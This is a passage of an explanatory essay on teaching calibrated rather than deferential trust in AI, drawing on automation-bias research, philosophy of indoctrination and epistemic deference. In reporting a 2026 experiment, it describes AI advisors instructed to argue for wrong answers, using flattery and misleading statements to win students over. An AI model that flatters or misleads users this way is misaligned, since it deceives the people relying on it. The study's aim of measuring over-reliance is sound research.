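# Teaching calibrated rather than deferential trust in AI systems

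## What calibrated and deferential trust mean

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Deferential trust is acceptance based on a source's standing, and it would stay the same if the source became less reliable. Researchers developed the idea of calibration while studying pilots, ship crews and plant operators. People who ask chatbots about their health now also have to judge how much to trust a system.

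People can trust AI too much or too little. Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old father from Ireland, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. Its answers wrongly reassured him that cancer was unlikely, so he put off seeing a doctor, and months later he learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. The OECD's AI incident monitor describes his case in *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025). Marly Garnreiter, a young woman in Paris, made the opposite mistake. In early 2024 she had night sweats and itchy skin, which she put down to stress and grief after her father's death. ChatGPT's reply raised the possibility of blood cancer, but she dismissed it. Nearly a year later doctors confirmed that she had the disease, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV's *ChatGPT Diagnoses Woman With Cancer, Year Later, Doctors Confirm It* (2025).

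Neither story proves that the person trusted ChatGPT too much or too little. If a system is right about sore throats nine times in ten, a patient who trusts it to exactly that degree can still be misled. Judging whether that trust was warranted requires the system's record over many such questions. How to act on an answer is a separate question that depends on the stakes. When cancer is a possibility, even well-founded confidence in a reassuring reply is a poor reason to skip the doctor.

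### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what people think of a system and what they do with its answers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or actions. Lee and See borrowed this scheme from Ajzen and Fishbein's general theory of action, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

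Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, point out that official frameworks such as the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI deal with this side only, by laying down what a system must be like. A safe system that nobody understands, they argue, meets either blind acceptance or blanket rejection, and they want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal. (They also credit Lee and See with defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. That definition is older, and the 2004 paper sets it aside, because it confuses trust with the other things that move people to act.)

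People can follow an AI's advice even when they say they are unlikely to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI advisor instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. In one group, the advisor argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. At the end, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% of them had switched to its answer on the fifth question. They had felt very unsure about that question, so some would have switched anyway, and their opinion of the advisor may have fallen further by the time they took the survey. Still, a teacher who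 saw only the questionnaires would have overestimated how well the students' scepticism protected them.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures of reliance their usual names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. (They added "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a job without regard for how it affects the people left doing it.) They trace disuse largely to false alarms, which can outnumber real ones even when the alarm is accurate. If a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, and an alarm is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a fault, it will give about ten false alarms for every real one. It is understandable that operators who see this learn to ignore it.

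Lee and See's examples come from transport and industry. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

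Studies of AI advice now mostly measure reliance one answer at a time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. One group of people can show plenty of both. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, the AI gave correct advice on 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of all trials, and 20.8 percentage points of that were overrides of correct advice. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the incorrect advice. They judged the advice correctly on roughly 64% of trials, whereas always following it would have been right on 75%. They needed more discernment, the ability to tell right output from wrong, because more scepticism across the board would have reduced their over-reliance but increased their under-reliance.

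### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka sorts the mistakes it causes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow the aid's advice although it is wrong. Commission errors can happen because an operator never looks at the other instruments, or because the operator looks at them but gives the aid's advice more weight.

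Skitka's first experiment put 80 students through a simulated flying task in which they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and followed a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges were always accurate. The monitor failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the monitor's instructions contradicted the instruments. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never followed them.

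These students estimated the monitor's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%. Their attitude was too distrustful, yet they relied on the monitor too much when it failed. It still helped them overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students working alone. The harm from automation bias was concentrated in a few events, so an average score would have hidden it.

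Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A person who seldom checks a pocket calculator is not complacent, because calculators are very reliable. Complacency also differs from a trusting temperament. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with high scores on a "complacency" questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while people with low scores caught 18.7%. Trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to what a machine can do, a possibility Lee and See thought worth investigating.

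### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own capability, rather than trusting the whole system to the same degree. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as capability changes from one moment or situation to the next, rather than reflecting only the long-run average.

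Calibration on average is not enough. Suppose someone asks a system 100 questions, 80 routine and 20 unusual. It answers 95% of the routine ones and 50% of the unusual ones correctly, so it gets 76 plus 10, or 86, right. The user has a good sense of this overall accuracy and gives every answer an 86% chance of being right.

| Questions | Number | Right answers | Reliability | User's trust | Mismatch |
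|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 76 | 95% | 86% | 9 points too low |
| Unusual | 20 | 10 | 50% | 86% | 36 points too high |
| All | 100 | 86 | 86% | 86% | none |

The mismatches cancel exactly, because 80 times 9 and 20 times 36 both come to 720. This user knows exactly how often the system is right overall but has no basis for choosing which answers to check. Suppose there is time to check 20 answers, and a check always exposes an error. Checking 20 answers at random catches 2.8 of the 14 errors on average, while checking the 20 unusual questions catches 10. Both strategies take the same effort, so the whole gain comes from resolution. Calibrated trust in the full sense therefore means trust that matches the system's reliability on each type of case.

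The example also shows how resolution differs from functional specificity. A user who trusts routine answers at 88% and unusual ones at 84% distinguishes between two kinds of question, so the trust is functionally specific. Its resolution is still poor, because trust differs by only four points when reliability differs by 45.

General disclaimers cannot help users tell more reliable answers from less reliable ones. In August 2025, doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with sodium bromide after taking diet advice from ChatGPT. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on the output as a sole source. That instruction applies equally to answers that are 95% reliable and answers that are 50% reliable.

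### Deferential trust

You can't tell why a person relies on a system from how much they rely on it. Suppose two accountants use the same system for tax questions, which it answers correctly 95% of the time, and both accept nearly all its answers. Ruth accepts them because she has compared dozens with the tax code, and she still checks a few each week. Daniel accepts them because the head of the firm told him the system was the best on the market. A month's log of accepted answers would look the same for both. Then an update lowers the system's accuracy on pension questions to 60%. Ruth finds errors in her weekly checks and stops accepting pension answers unchecked. Daniel keeps accepting them because nothing has changed his reason for doing so.

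Rejection can be deferential too. A pupil who avoids AI because a teacher called it unreliable will go on avoiding it after it has improved. (How such teaching relates to indoctrination is a separate and disputed question.)

We can tell Ruth from Daniel by varying the system's reliability and watching what people do, which is close to what Jones and colleagues did across groups. When students never learned the correct answers, an advisor that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded them on the fifth 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an advisor that had been right every time. When students did see the correct answers, the always-wrong advisor persuaded them 61% of the time and the always-right one 95%. A further experiment assigned feedback at random and used a final question that each student had answered correctly and with confidence. With feedback, the always-wrong advisor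 talked 21% of students out of their correct answer and the always-right one 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Without feedback, these students behaved like Daniel, but they may not have trusted the advisor as he does. Among comparable students who saw the correct answers, fewer followed the always-wrong advisor, so at least part of the apparent deference was probably due to missing information. The advisor's standing doesn't fully explain the students' behavior either. In the experiment with the confident students, some saw only a single line, attributed to "the LLM Assistant", that presented a wrong answer as correct and gave no argument. They went along with it 17% of the time on the final question, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation. If the label had carried the authority, the two rates should have been much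 closer. The experiments were also limited, since students had no money at stake and knew the advisor only through five short conversations. Still, the difference between lacking feedback and ignoring it matters for teaching, because people who would ignore feedback need a different kind of help from those who only need a way to get it.

This is urgent because AI models change quickly. Suppose a new version of the system in the worked example gets 90% of the unusual questions right. A student who memorised that it "cannot do" unusual questions, and gives its answers to them a 50% chance of being right, now underestimates it by 40 percentage points, even though the lesson was true when it was taught. Lessons about a model's manner can also go out of date. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model. The two versions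 they used were dated less than six months apart. On the same questions, flattery appeared in 40% of GPT-4.5's conversations and 8% of GPT-5's, while misleading statements in support of false answers rose from 66% to 84%. A class taught to be on guard when a chatbot flatters would have had much less flattery to notice, even though misleading statements had become more common.

Anyone who designs teaching about calibrated trust has to decide at what point it would become indoctrination, when deferring to an AI system is reasonable, and how to measure whether trust matches reliability. They also have to choose between explanation, warning and practice with failures, and decide which checking habits and skills learners must keep and what overseers and the public must be able to do. They then have to find out whether a given curriculum or law achieves any of this.

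## When teaching becomes indoctrination

Before the 1920s many people used "indoctrination" as another word for education, as Merry (2005) notes in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, but today it is an accusation. Philosophers of education have tried to define it by what a teacher teaches, how she teaches it, what she intends, or how she affects her pupils' state of mind. All four definitions fit the notorious cases, such as schooling under the Nazis, but they give different results for ordinary lessons, including lessons about AI.

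Suppose a school gives its 12-year-olds a chatbot for history homework. It answers 18 of 20 questions on general history correctly, but only 8 of 20 on the history of their town. Mrs Hall promotes the chatbot by telling her class that leading experts built it, showing them a few impressive answers and having them repeat that it knows more than any teacher. Mr Price drills his pupils in suspicion by making them copy out "It makes things up" twenty times and taking marks off anyone who quotes the chatbot. Ms Dunn gives her class 20 questions of each kind and has them check the chatbot's answers against the textbook and the town archive and count the mistakes. Most people would prefer Ms Dunn's lesson, but it is harder to say whether either of her colleagues is indoctrinating anyone.

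### Content, method and intention

On a content account, to indoctrinate is to teach an ideology or doctrine. This would explain why nobody accuses a teacher of indoctrinating pupils into Pythagoras's theorem, as Beddor (2023) points out in a set of teaching slides. Raimondi (2021), whose thesis *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* reviews the debate, lists Antony Flew and the pair Gregory and Woods among the philosophers who restrict indoctrination to doctrines. For Flew these were doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. Gregory and Woods added that a doctrine commits people to a way of life, and that its believers come to treat it as a truth nothing can count against. (In a short introduction to the subject, Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, cites J. P. White's 1967 essay for the content view, but Raimondi describes White as one of its critics.)

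White objected to defining indoctrination as the teaching of an ideology, because people who worry about indoctrination have more than ideology in mind. Some teachers fix in their pupils the belief that their own intelligence is limited, and that belief belongs to no religion or party. Beddor's counterexample is a "Darwinist re-education center" where inmates recite *The Origin of Species* at dawn and anyone who voices a doubt has to scrub the latrines. The inmates come out fervent believers in a well-supported scientific theory, but this still looks like a paradigm case of indoctrination. The definition is also too broad because, as Ranalli observes, teaching children why democracy is just promotes an ideology too.

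On a content account, none of the three history teachers indoctrinates, because a chatbot's accuracy is not a doctrine. That seems too lenient toward Mr Price, whose lesson is a mild version of the re-education centre's, with a different text to recite.

Method accounts place the fault in how pupils come to believe. In the version Ranalli calls promising, a teacher indoctrinates by getting pupils to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally, as in a class where anyone who questions God's existence gets a penalty. Atkinson, one of the philosophers Raimondi discusses, compared education to training and indoctrination to drilling. A trained person knows how to proceed and why, while a drilled person applies rules of thumb mechanically. By this standard Mrs Hall and Mr Price both indoctrinate, and Ms Dunn doesn't. (If Mr Price left his class with only a feeling of unease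 about chatbots and no belief, John Wilson, another philosopher in Raimondi's survey, would have called it conditioning instead.)

But teachers also drill multiplication tables, hand-washing and manners, and few people call that indoctrination. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, in a 2009 essay that Ranalli quotes, raise the opposite difficulty, which is that the most flagrant indoctrinators often teach arguments. Religious and political indoctrination commonly includes standard proofs that the heretics have reasoned badly. Mr Price could do the same if he replaced the copying with a lecture on how language models produce likely words, explained that likely words are sometimes false, and rehearsed an answer to everything a defender of the chatbot might say. His pupils would argue well but might be no more willing than before to look at a count of the chatbot's correct answers.

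Having pupils check a chatbot's answers can also mislead them. If Ms Dunn had chosen only questions about the town, her pupils would have checked the answers honestly and still concluded that the chatbot is usually wrong about history, because her choice of questions had determined the result.

Intention accounts define indoctrination by what the teacher is trying to do. Raimondi quotes the best-known version, from Ivan Snook's 1972 work, which says that a person indoctrinates by teaching a proposition with the intention that pupils believe it "regardless of the evidence". Snook counted as intended both what a teacher desires and what she foresees as likely or inevitable, but not what she merely could have foreseen. On this account, drilling multiplication tables is not usually indoctrination, because hardly any teacher would want pupils to keep believing them after a proof that they were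 wrong. A teacher who did want that would be indoctrinating, even if she drilled the tables in the same way as other teachers.

Crittenden objected that a teacher's good or bad faith makes no difference, because someone who sincerely but mistakenly thinks she has adequate evidence can still indoctrinate. Mrs Hall might be such a teacher, if she believes the brochure and would be delighted for a pupil to find a mistake in it. Snook would then have to say she was not indoctrinating, even though her pupils would leave in the same state as if she had been cynical. Merry argues that an attempt to indoctrinate is not yet indoctrination, because the pupils may not accept what they are taught. There is also a practical difficulty, since curriculum reviewers can rarely tell from a lesson plan what its writer hoped pupils would ignore.

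### Closed minds and credulous ones

As Siegel (2009) reports in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, Callan and Arena therefore defined indoctrination by its result, as teaching that brings about closed-minded belief. A person believes something closed-mindedly if she is unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons for contrary beliefs because she is too emotionally attached to its being true. The belief has become part of who she thinks she is. This definition covers the skilled arguer, who may study contrary evidence closely to win converts but whose own belief never depends on it. It also allows that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

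Ranalli's version does not require emotional attachment. In *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), he traces closed-minded belief to "epistemically insulating content", which includes a warning that taking the alternatives seriously is morally or intellectually wrong. Big Think's *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it*, which discusses his work, adds that people with such beliefs can be sharp and well educated.

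If Mr Price added the sentence "Only people it has already fooled will defend it" to his lesson, a pupil who later saw a classmate's tally of 18 right answers out of 20 would have an excuse to ignore the tally. Mrs Hall could get the same effect with "Only people who are scared of technology doubt it." On Ranalli's account, the added sentence matters more than the twenty lines of copying, because the teacher is telling pupils in advance what to think of anyone who brings them evidence.

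Some closed-mindedness seems harmless, or even good. Ranalli asks whether people who refuse to take climate change denial seriously are doing anything wrong. Battaly (2018), who defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, argues that it can be a virtue in "epistemically hostile environments", where engaging is likely to mislead a person. An AI advisor instructed to argue for false answers, like the one Jones and colleagues used in their experiments, is arguably such an environment, and a student who refused to discuss anything with it would have kept more correct answers. This is the best defence of Mr Price, but it depends on the chatbot being hostile in that sense, and the chatbot is right about general history nine times in ten.

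Indoctrination is also hard to prove. Merry doubts that anyone can be certain a person has lost the ability to change her mind, since even people who have been brainwashed sometimes see their error later. Others can recognize a closed mind only when the person meets contrary evidence, so a school would learn little from a test at the end of the lesson.

Mrs Hall's pupils raise a different difficulty if she never insults the doubters. They have no emotional stake in the chatbot and would change their minds if someone showed them its mistakes, but it never occurs to them to look for any. Callan and Arena would say that the pupils are credulous or intellectually lazy rather than closed-minded, and that she has not indoctrinated them. Siegel disagrees. He identifies indoctrination by a "non-evidential style of belief", a habit of believing without regard to evidence, which a teacher can produce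 without closing anyone's mind. He admits to conflicting intuitions, and his only argument is that his view fits better with his wider theory of education. He concedes that this fit is not enough to settle the matter.

The disagreement matters more for what a school should do than for how it should describe Mrs Hall. Credulous pupils need a chance to check, and one afternoon with the town archive might be enough, but pupils who have learned to explain the evidence away will do the same with whatever they find in the archive.

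### Drilled distrust

Mrs Hall's pupils accept everything the chatbot says, Mr Price's reject everything, and Ms Dunn's accept its answers on general history and reject those on town history until they have reason to do otherwise. Mr Price's pupils look more careful than Mrs Hall's, and a change in the chatbot can show whether they are. An update raises its score on town history from 8 to 18 out of 20, while its score on general history stays at 18. A pupil makes a mistake by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

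| Pupils | Mistakes in 40 before the update | Mistakes in 40 after it |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hall's | 14 | 4 |
| Mr Price's | 26 | 36 |
| Ms Dunn's, if they never test again | 10 | 20 |
| Ms Dunn's, if they repeat the test | 10 | 4 |

Neither Mrs Hall's nor Mr Price's pupils changed what they did when the chatbot changed, so both classes are deferential. Mrs Hall's pupils did well only by luck. If the update had instead lowered the chatbot's general history score to 8 out of 20, they would have made 24 mistakes and Mr Price's pupils only 16. Distrust feels like independence because it involves rejecting what a machine says, but Mr Price's pupils are deferring to him.

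Taking someone's word, especially an expert's, is often reasonable because nobody can check everything. But both classes lack a way to find out when what their teacher told them is out of date. Ms Dunn's pupils have a way, but if they never use it again, they do worse after the update than the class that believed the sales pitch.

### Indoctrination without an indoctrinator

So far this section has treated each teacher as working alone, which is unrealistic. In *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), Rebecca Taylor criticises accounts like Callan and Arena's for focusing on one indoctrinator and one victim, and for covering only the loss of knowledge when understanding is also at risk. She proposes a system-based account, in which people with authority jointly produce or reinforce closed-mindedness.

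The rest of the school reinforces Mrs Hall's lesson, which might look innocent on its own. The head has announced that the school is "AI-first", the supplier provided Mrs Hall's slides, and the homework system accepts only answers that match the chatbot's. Mr Price's pupils face the opposite pressure. The exam board bans chatbots, parents forward alarming headlines, and older pupils mock anyone who uses a chatbot. A pupil in either position hears one view from everyone she has reason to respect. Who writes and pays for AI courses also affects what she hears. The same lesson can contribute to indoctrination in one school and be a healthy corrective in another, so a reviewer cannot judge it from the lesson plan alone.

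In *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2025) lists technological systems among the sources of indoctrination, alongside institutions, ideologies and individuals. These sources all lead people systematically to ignore relevant alternatives to what they have learned, "by accident or by design". A chatbot might therefore help to indoctrinate people about itself. If it gave one confident answer to every disputed question, and pupils had nowhere else to look, they would rarely encounter anything that could shake their trust in it. In *Does indoctrination still matter?*, Hand (2025) resists this widening of the concept and defends the older view that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching.

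Raimondi also looks beyond education, but her account still involves an indoctrinator. Building on the philosopher Gideon Yaffe, she treats indoctrination as manipulation that shapes which facts a person treats as reasons. Yaffe imagined two people who both give money to the cult leader David Koresh. One has come to believe, under Koresh's influence, that Koresh is the messiah. The other concludes from reading tea leaves that Koresh is trustworthy. The second person may soon lose faith in tea leaves, but Koresh steps in whenever the first begins to waver.

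This gives a reason to look beyond the lesson, at whether anyone with an interest in a pupil's belief keeps repairing it, as a supplier would if it met each reported error with more reassurance. Raimondi also warns that giving an indoctrinated person the missing evidence can backfire and harden the belief. She recommends working on people's feelings and making them aware of how they handle evidence. That is a philosopher's proposal, not a trial result, but it suggests that once Mr Price has taught his pupils to see the chatbot's defenders as dupes, they may need more than a list of its successes.

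### The paradox of indoctrination

Ms Dunn's lesson also has a weak point. Her pupils had to accept some standard before they could test anything, and they took her word that the archive is more reliable than the chatbot and that counting mistakes in 40 answers is a sensible way to judge.

The general form of this problem is the paradox of indoctrination, which Macmillan (1983) set out in *On Certainty and indoctrination*. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Thinking* (2025) reprints, he writes that students "must be indoctrinated in order not to be indoctrinated". Modern democratic education aims for students to hold beliefs on rational grounds and give them up when better-grounded ones come along. To do this, it seems, they must first acquire a belief in rational methods that is itself beyond challenge. They would then hold that belief in the way it tells them not to hold any belief.

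Siegel replies by separating indoctrination from inculcation. He grants that every society inculcates ideas in children too young to assess them, but some of these ideas are "redeemable by reasons", meaning that the children can replace the original basis for the belief with good grounds as they grow up. An indoctrinated belief is not redeemable, because the person holds it without regard to evidence. Lang (2009), in *The DDI, ESK, and ME*, quotes Siegel on the child who has no justification yet but will respond to reasons when they come. A six-year-old who checks the chatbot's answers only because Ms Dunn said so can be in this position.

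Alexander (1996), in *Rationality and Redemption*, argues that the reply fails for rationality itself. A child who has learned to ask for reasons will eventually ask why she should care about reasons, and any answer already assumes that she should. If the belief that reasons matter cannot be redeemed, he argues, no other belief can, and the distinction between inculcation and indoctrination collapses. In *Can Reasons for Rationality Be Redeemed?* (1996), Siegel responds that anyone who seriously rejects rationality as mistaken is already relying on reasons. Someone who rejects it for no reason may be impossible to persuade, but that does not mean rationality lacks good grounds. Alexander had anticipated the argument that the questioner already relies on reasons, citing Robert Ennis's point that it would show only that the questioner is committed to rationality, not that the commitment is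 justified.

Ms Dunn doesn't need philosophers to settle that question. She has to make sure her pupils can later find support for the particular things they took on trust, not convince someone who cares nothing for reasons. Pupils can compare the archive with gravestones and old newspapers, or have two groups draw separate samples of 40 questions and see how far the counts differ. These checks don't justify reason as such, but they let pupils test what she told them.

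Merry partly defends teaching that does not appeal to reason. He argues that young children need some settled commitments before they can reflect on anything, and that a belief acquired non-rationally can still belong to an autonomous adult. He draws on George Sher and William Bennett, who hold that a teacher may instil good habits first and supply the reasons when the child can follow them. This defence holds only if the teaching does not cripple the child's later ability to reflect. Merry is also much less tolerant of beliefs that contradict or ignore known evidence than of beliefs that no evidence could test, such as belief in reincarnation.

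Merry's defence of teaching untestable beliefs does not justify a teacher who simply announces how often a chatbot is right, because that claim is easy to test. His defence does apply to habits: "Always ask an adult before you act on a health answer" is a reasonable rule for a seven-year-old who could not follow the reasons for it. The rule would stop being reasonable if the school punished a 15-year-old for asking why.

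### How far can a neutral test go?

Sonia Maria Pavel (2026), in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that the search for a line between teaching and indoctrination is misguided. She begins with what hangs on classroom walls. An American flag might count as nationalist indoctrination, and adding other countries' flags only starts new disputes. A teacher in Idaho was reprimanded for partisanship over a sign that said "Everyone is welcome here" and showed hands of different skin tones. Bare walls shape children too. Pavel asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about their country.

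Pavel's second case is university teaching. A student's only course in political philosophy may or may not include Marx, and the student cannot evaluate that choice without becoming something close to a professional philosopher. Pavel says her own first course shaped her in ways she could not rationally control. Critical thinking grows out of a language, family habits and attachments that nobody chose, so any definition that treats non-rational influence as indoctrination will also apply to how reasonable people are formed. System-based accounts are the most promising in her view, but she thinks they rely on unstated value judgements. For example, closed-minded devotion to liberty would probably arouse less suspicion than closed-minded devotion to a religion. She concludes that talk of indoctrination lets people avoid the question of what schools should teach.

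Lang reviewed the literature extensively and found no recorded case in which the dominant philosophical concept of indoctrination had identified an actual indoctrinator or led one to teach differently. Ranalli's 2025 book describes public accusations of indoctrination as political propaganda that can itself lead to indoctrination. A school board that called Mr Price an indoctrinator would probably start a fight about AI and learn little about his lesson.

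Her case is weaker when she goes from arguing that no neutral test settles everything to giving up on the distinction. Callan, Arena and Siegel all accept that indoctrination comes in degrees, and a vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. Hand rejects the claim that indoctrination is unavoidable, and Merry thinks that calling all moral instruction indoctrination trivialises the word. Ranalli's structural account also avoids her complaint about double standards, because he says that people can be indoctrinated into liberal democratic beliefs as much as fascist ones. His account still requires judgement, because it depends on whether people ignore *relevant* alternatives. Someone has to decide that a flat Earth, for example, is not a relevant alternative, and Ranalli acknowledges that philosophers dispute what makes an alternative relevant.

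Lessons about how far to trust a chatbot are easier than lessons about flags in this respect. No record could show that a second grader's patriotism is too high, but anyone can count a chatbot's right answers, and a school can find out whether its pupils' trust changes when the count does. People who disagree about whether AI is good for society could still agree on the result. Pavel's argument still fully applies to the choices around the count: whether children should use a chatbot for homework at all, which subjects are worth testing, and how many errors are acceptable in exchange for the time saved. Ms Dunn makes a choice about the first by bringing a chatbot into the classroom, and measuring its accuracy won't tell her whether she was right to do so.

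### Questions for a curriculum designer

A designer can use the debate without deciding which definition is correct, by putting these questions to a draft lesson:

- If the AI system became much better or much worse next month, how would pupils who had taken this lesson find out?
- Who chose the examples? Pupils who pick some of the test questions themselves depend less on the teacher's selection.
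- What happens to a pupil who comes back with evidence against the lesson? Mr Price's marking policy answers this more clearly than anything he says in class.
- Does the lesson give pupils a reason to look down on people who reach the opposite conclusion, or make using AI (or refusing it) part of what sort of person they are?
- Which rules will pupils have to take on trust for now, and in which year will someone explain them?
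- What else are pupils hearing about the system, from the head, their parents, its supplier and the system itself? A lesson that is balanced on paper may be the fifth voice on the same side.
- Which parts of the lesson rest on the system's record, and which on the school's view of how children ought to learn? Parents can check the former and are entitled to argue about the latter, so the school should tell them which is which.

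## When deferring to an AI system is reasonable

Ms Dunn's pupils could count the chatbot's mistakes because the town archive already held the answers. Most people who consult an expert have no such record to check against. A patient who asks about a drug interaction can't run the trials herself, and a juror can't repeat the DNA test. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers were debating when such people should take an expert's word, and how completely. Some of them make a stronger case for deference than teachers of critical thinking usually acknowledge.

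### Letting an expert's word replace one's own reasons

John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* notes that people have little evidence for most of what they believe. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, without having done the research himself. A layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, even if she could not state or assess the expert's reasons herself. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment. He concluded that it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on working everything out for herself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

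Linda Zagzebski went further in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to figure it out myself. Their belief should then replace my own reasons on the question rather than be weighed alongside them. Zagzebski adapted this idea, called pre-emption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The argument for it is that if a doctor is right more often than I am and I weigh my opinion against hers, my opinion will sometimes override hers, usually when she was right.

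Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves the hearer without her own reasons when she most needs them. Suppose a pharmacist who has been reliable for years tells a customer to take forty tablets at once. The customer knows she has never taken any medicine in doses like that. If the pharmacist's word has replaced everything she believed about doses, she has no way to notice that the advice is absurd. Lackey would rather people treat experts as advisers and weigh their word as strong evidence alongside everything else they know.

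A defender of pre-emption can reply that the customer may treat the absurdity as evidence about the pharmacist, who may have misread the label, rather than about the tablets. That seems right, but it concedes a lot, because the customer can only do this if she keeps her own beliefs about doses and consults them. The remaining policy is to defer in ordinary cases while still watching for absurd advice. How readily she should stop deferring can partly be calculated.

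### When overriding helps

Suppose an AI system answers a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a person answers them correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether the other is.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63% | 27% |
| AI wrong | 7% | 3% |

They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right in 27 of those 34. A person who always goes along with it scores 90%. Now let her override it sometimes. Call *h* the share of the 7% in which she overrides, which helps, and *f* the share of the 27% in which she overrides, which hurts:

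accuracy = 0.90 + 0.07*h* − 0.27*f*

Overriding the AI improves her accuracy only if 0.07*h* is larger than 0.27*f*, so *h*/*f* must exceed 27/7, or about 3.9. She has to be almost four times as likely to override when only she is right as when only the AI is right. If she overrides in 60% of the cases where only she is right and 10% of those where only the AI is right, her accuracy is 91.5%. If the second figure is 20%, her accuracy falls to 88.8% and she would have done better to defer. If she tosses a coin at each disagreement, *h* and *f* are both one half and her accuracy drops to 80%.

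In general the bar is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. It climbs steeply as the AI improves, while the prize shrinks. For a person who is right 70% of the time:

| AI's accuracy | *h*/*f* must exceed | Most that overriding could add |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 14 points |
| 90% | 3.9 | 7 points |
| 95% | 8.1 | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 42 | 0.7 points |

At 99%, someone who wrongly overrides more than about 2.4% of the time can't break even, however many of the AI's errors she catches.

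People in experiments can be much less selective about overriding an AI than they need to be to outperform it. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time across all its advice, including cases in which participants would have agreed with it anyway. Overriding it could therefore improve accuracy only if participants were more than 3 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but they were only 1.4 times as likely.

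If anything, assuming independent errors overstates how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, because both tend to get trick questions wrong. If both were right on 66% of questions instead of 63%, only the person would be right on 4% and only the AI on 24%, and the bar would rise from 3.9 to 6.

But 70% is an average, and people know some things much better than others. Suppose she is right 97% of the time about the street where she grew up. Her odds of being right about it are then 32 to 1, compared with the AI's 9 to 1, so when they disagree she is right nearly four times in five. Under strict pre-emption, she would have to ignore that knowledge. On the rival total evidence view, an authority's judgement should be one consideration among others. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* defends a version of this view for AI. An ideal reasoner would do better with the total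 evidence view. Whether a given person would do better is an empirical question, and it depends on how well she can tell the questions she knows about from the ones she only feels sure about.

The formula also counts every error as equally bad, and it leaves out whatever skill people lose by deferring all the time.

### A system that beats its users

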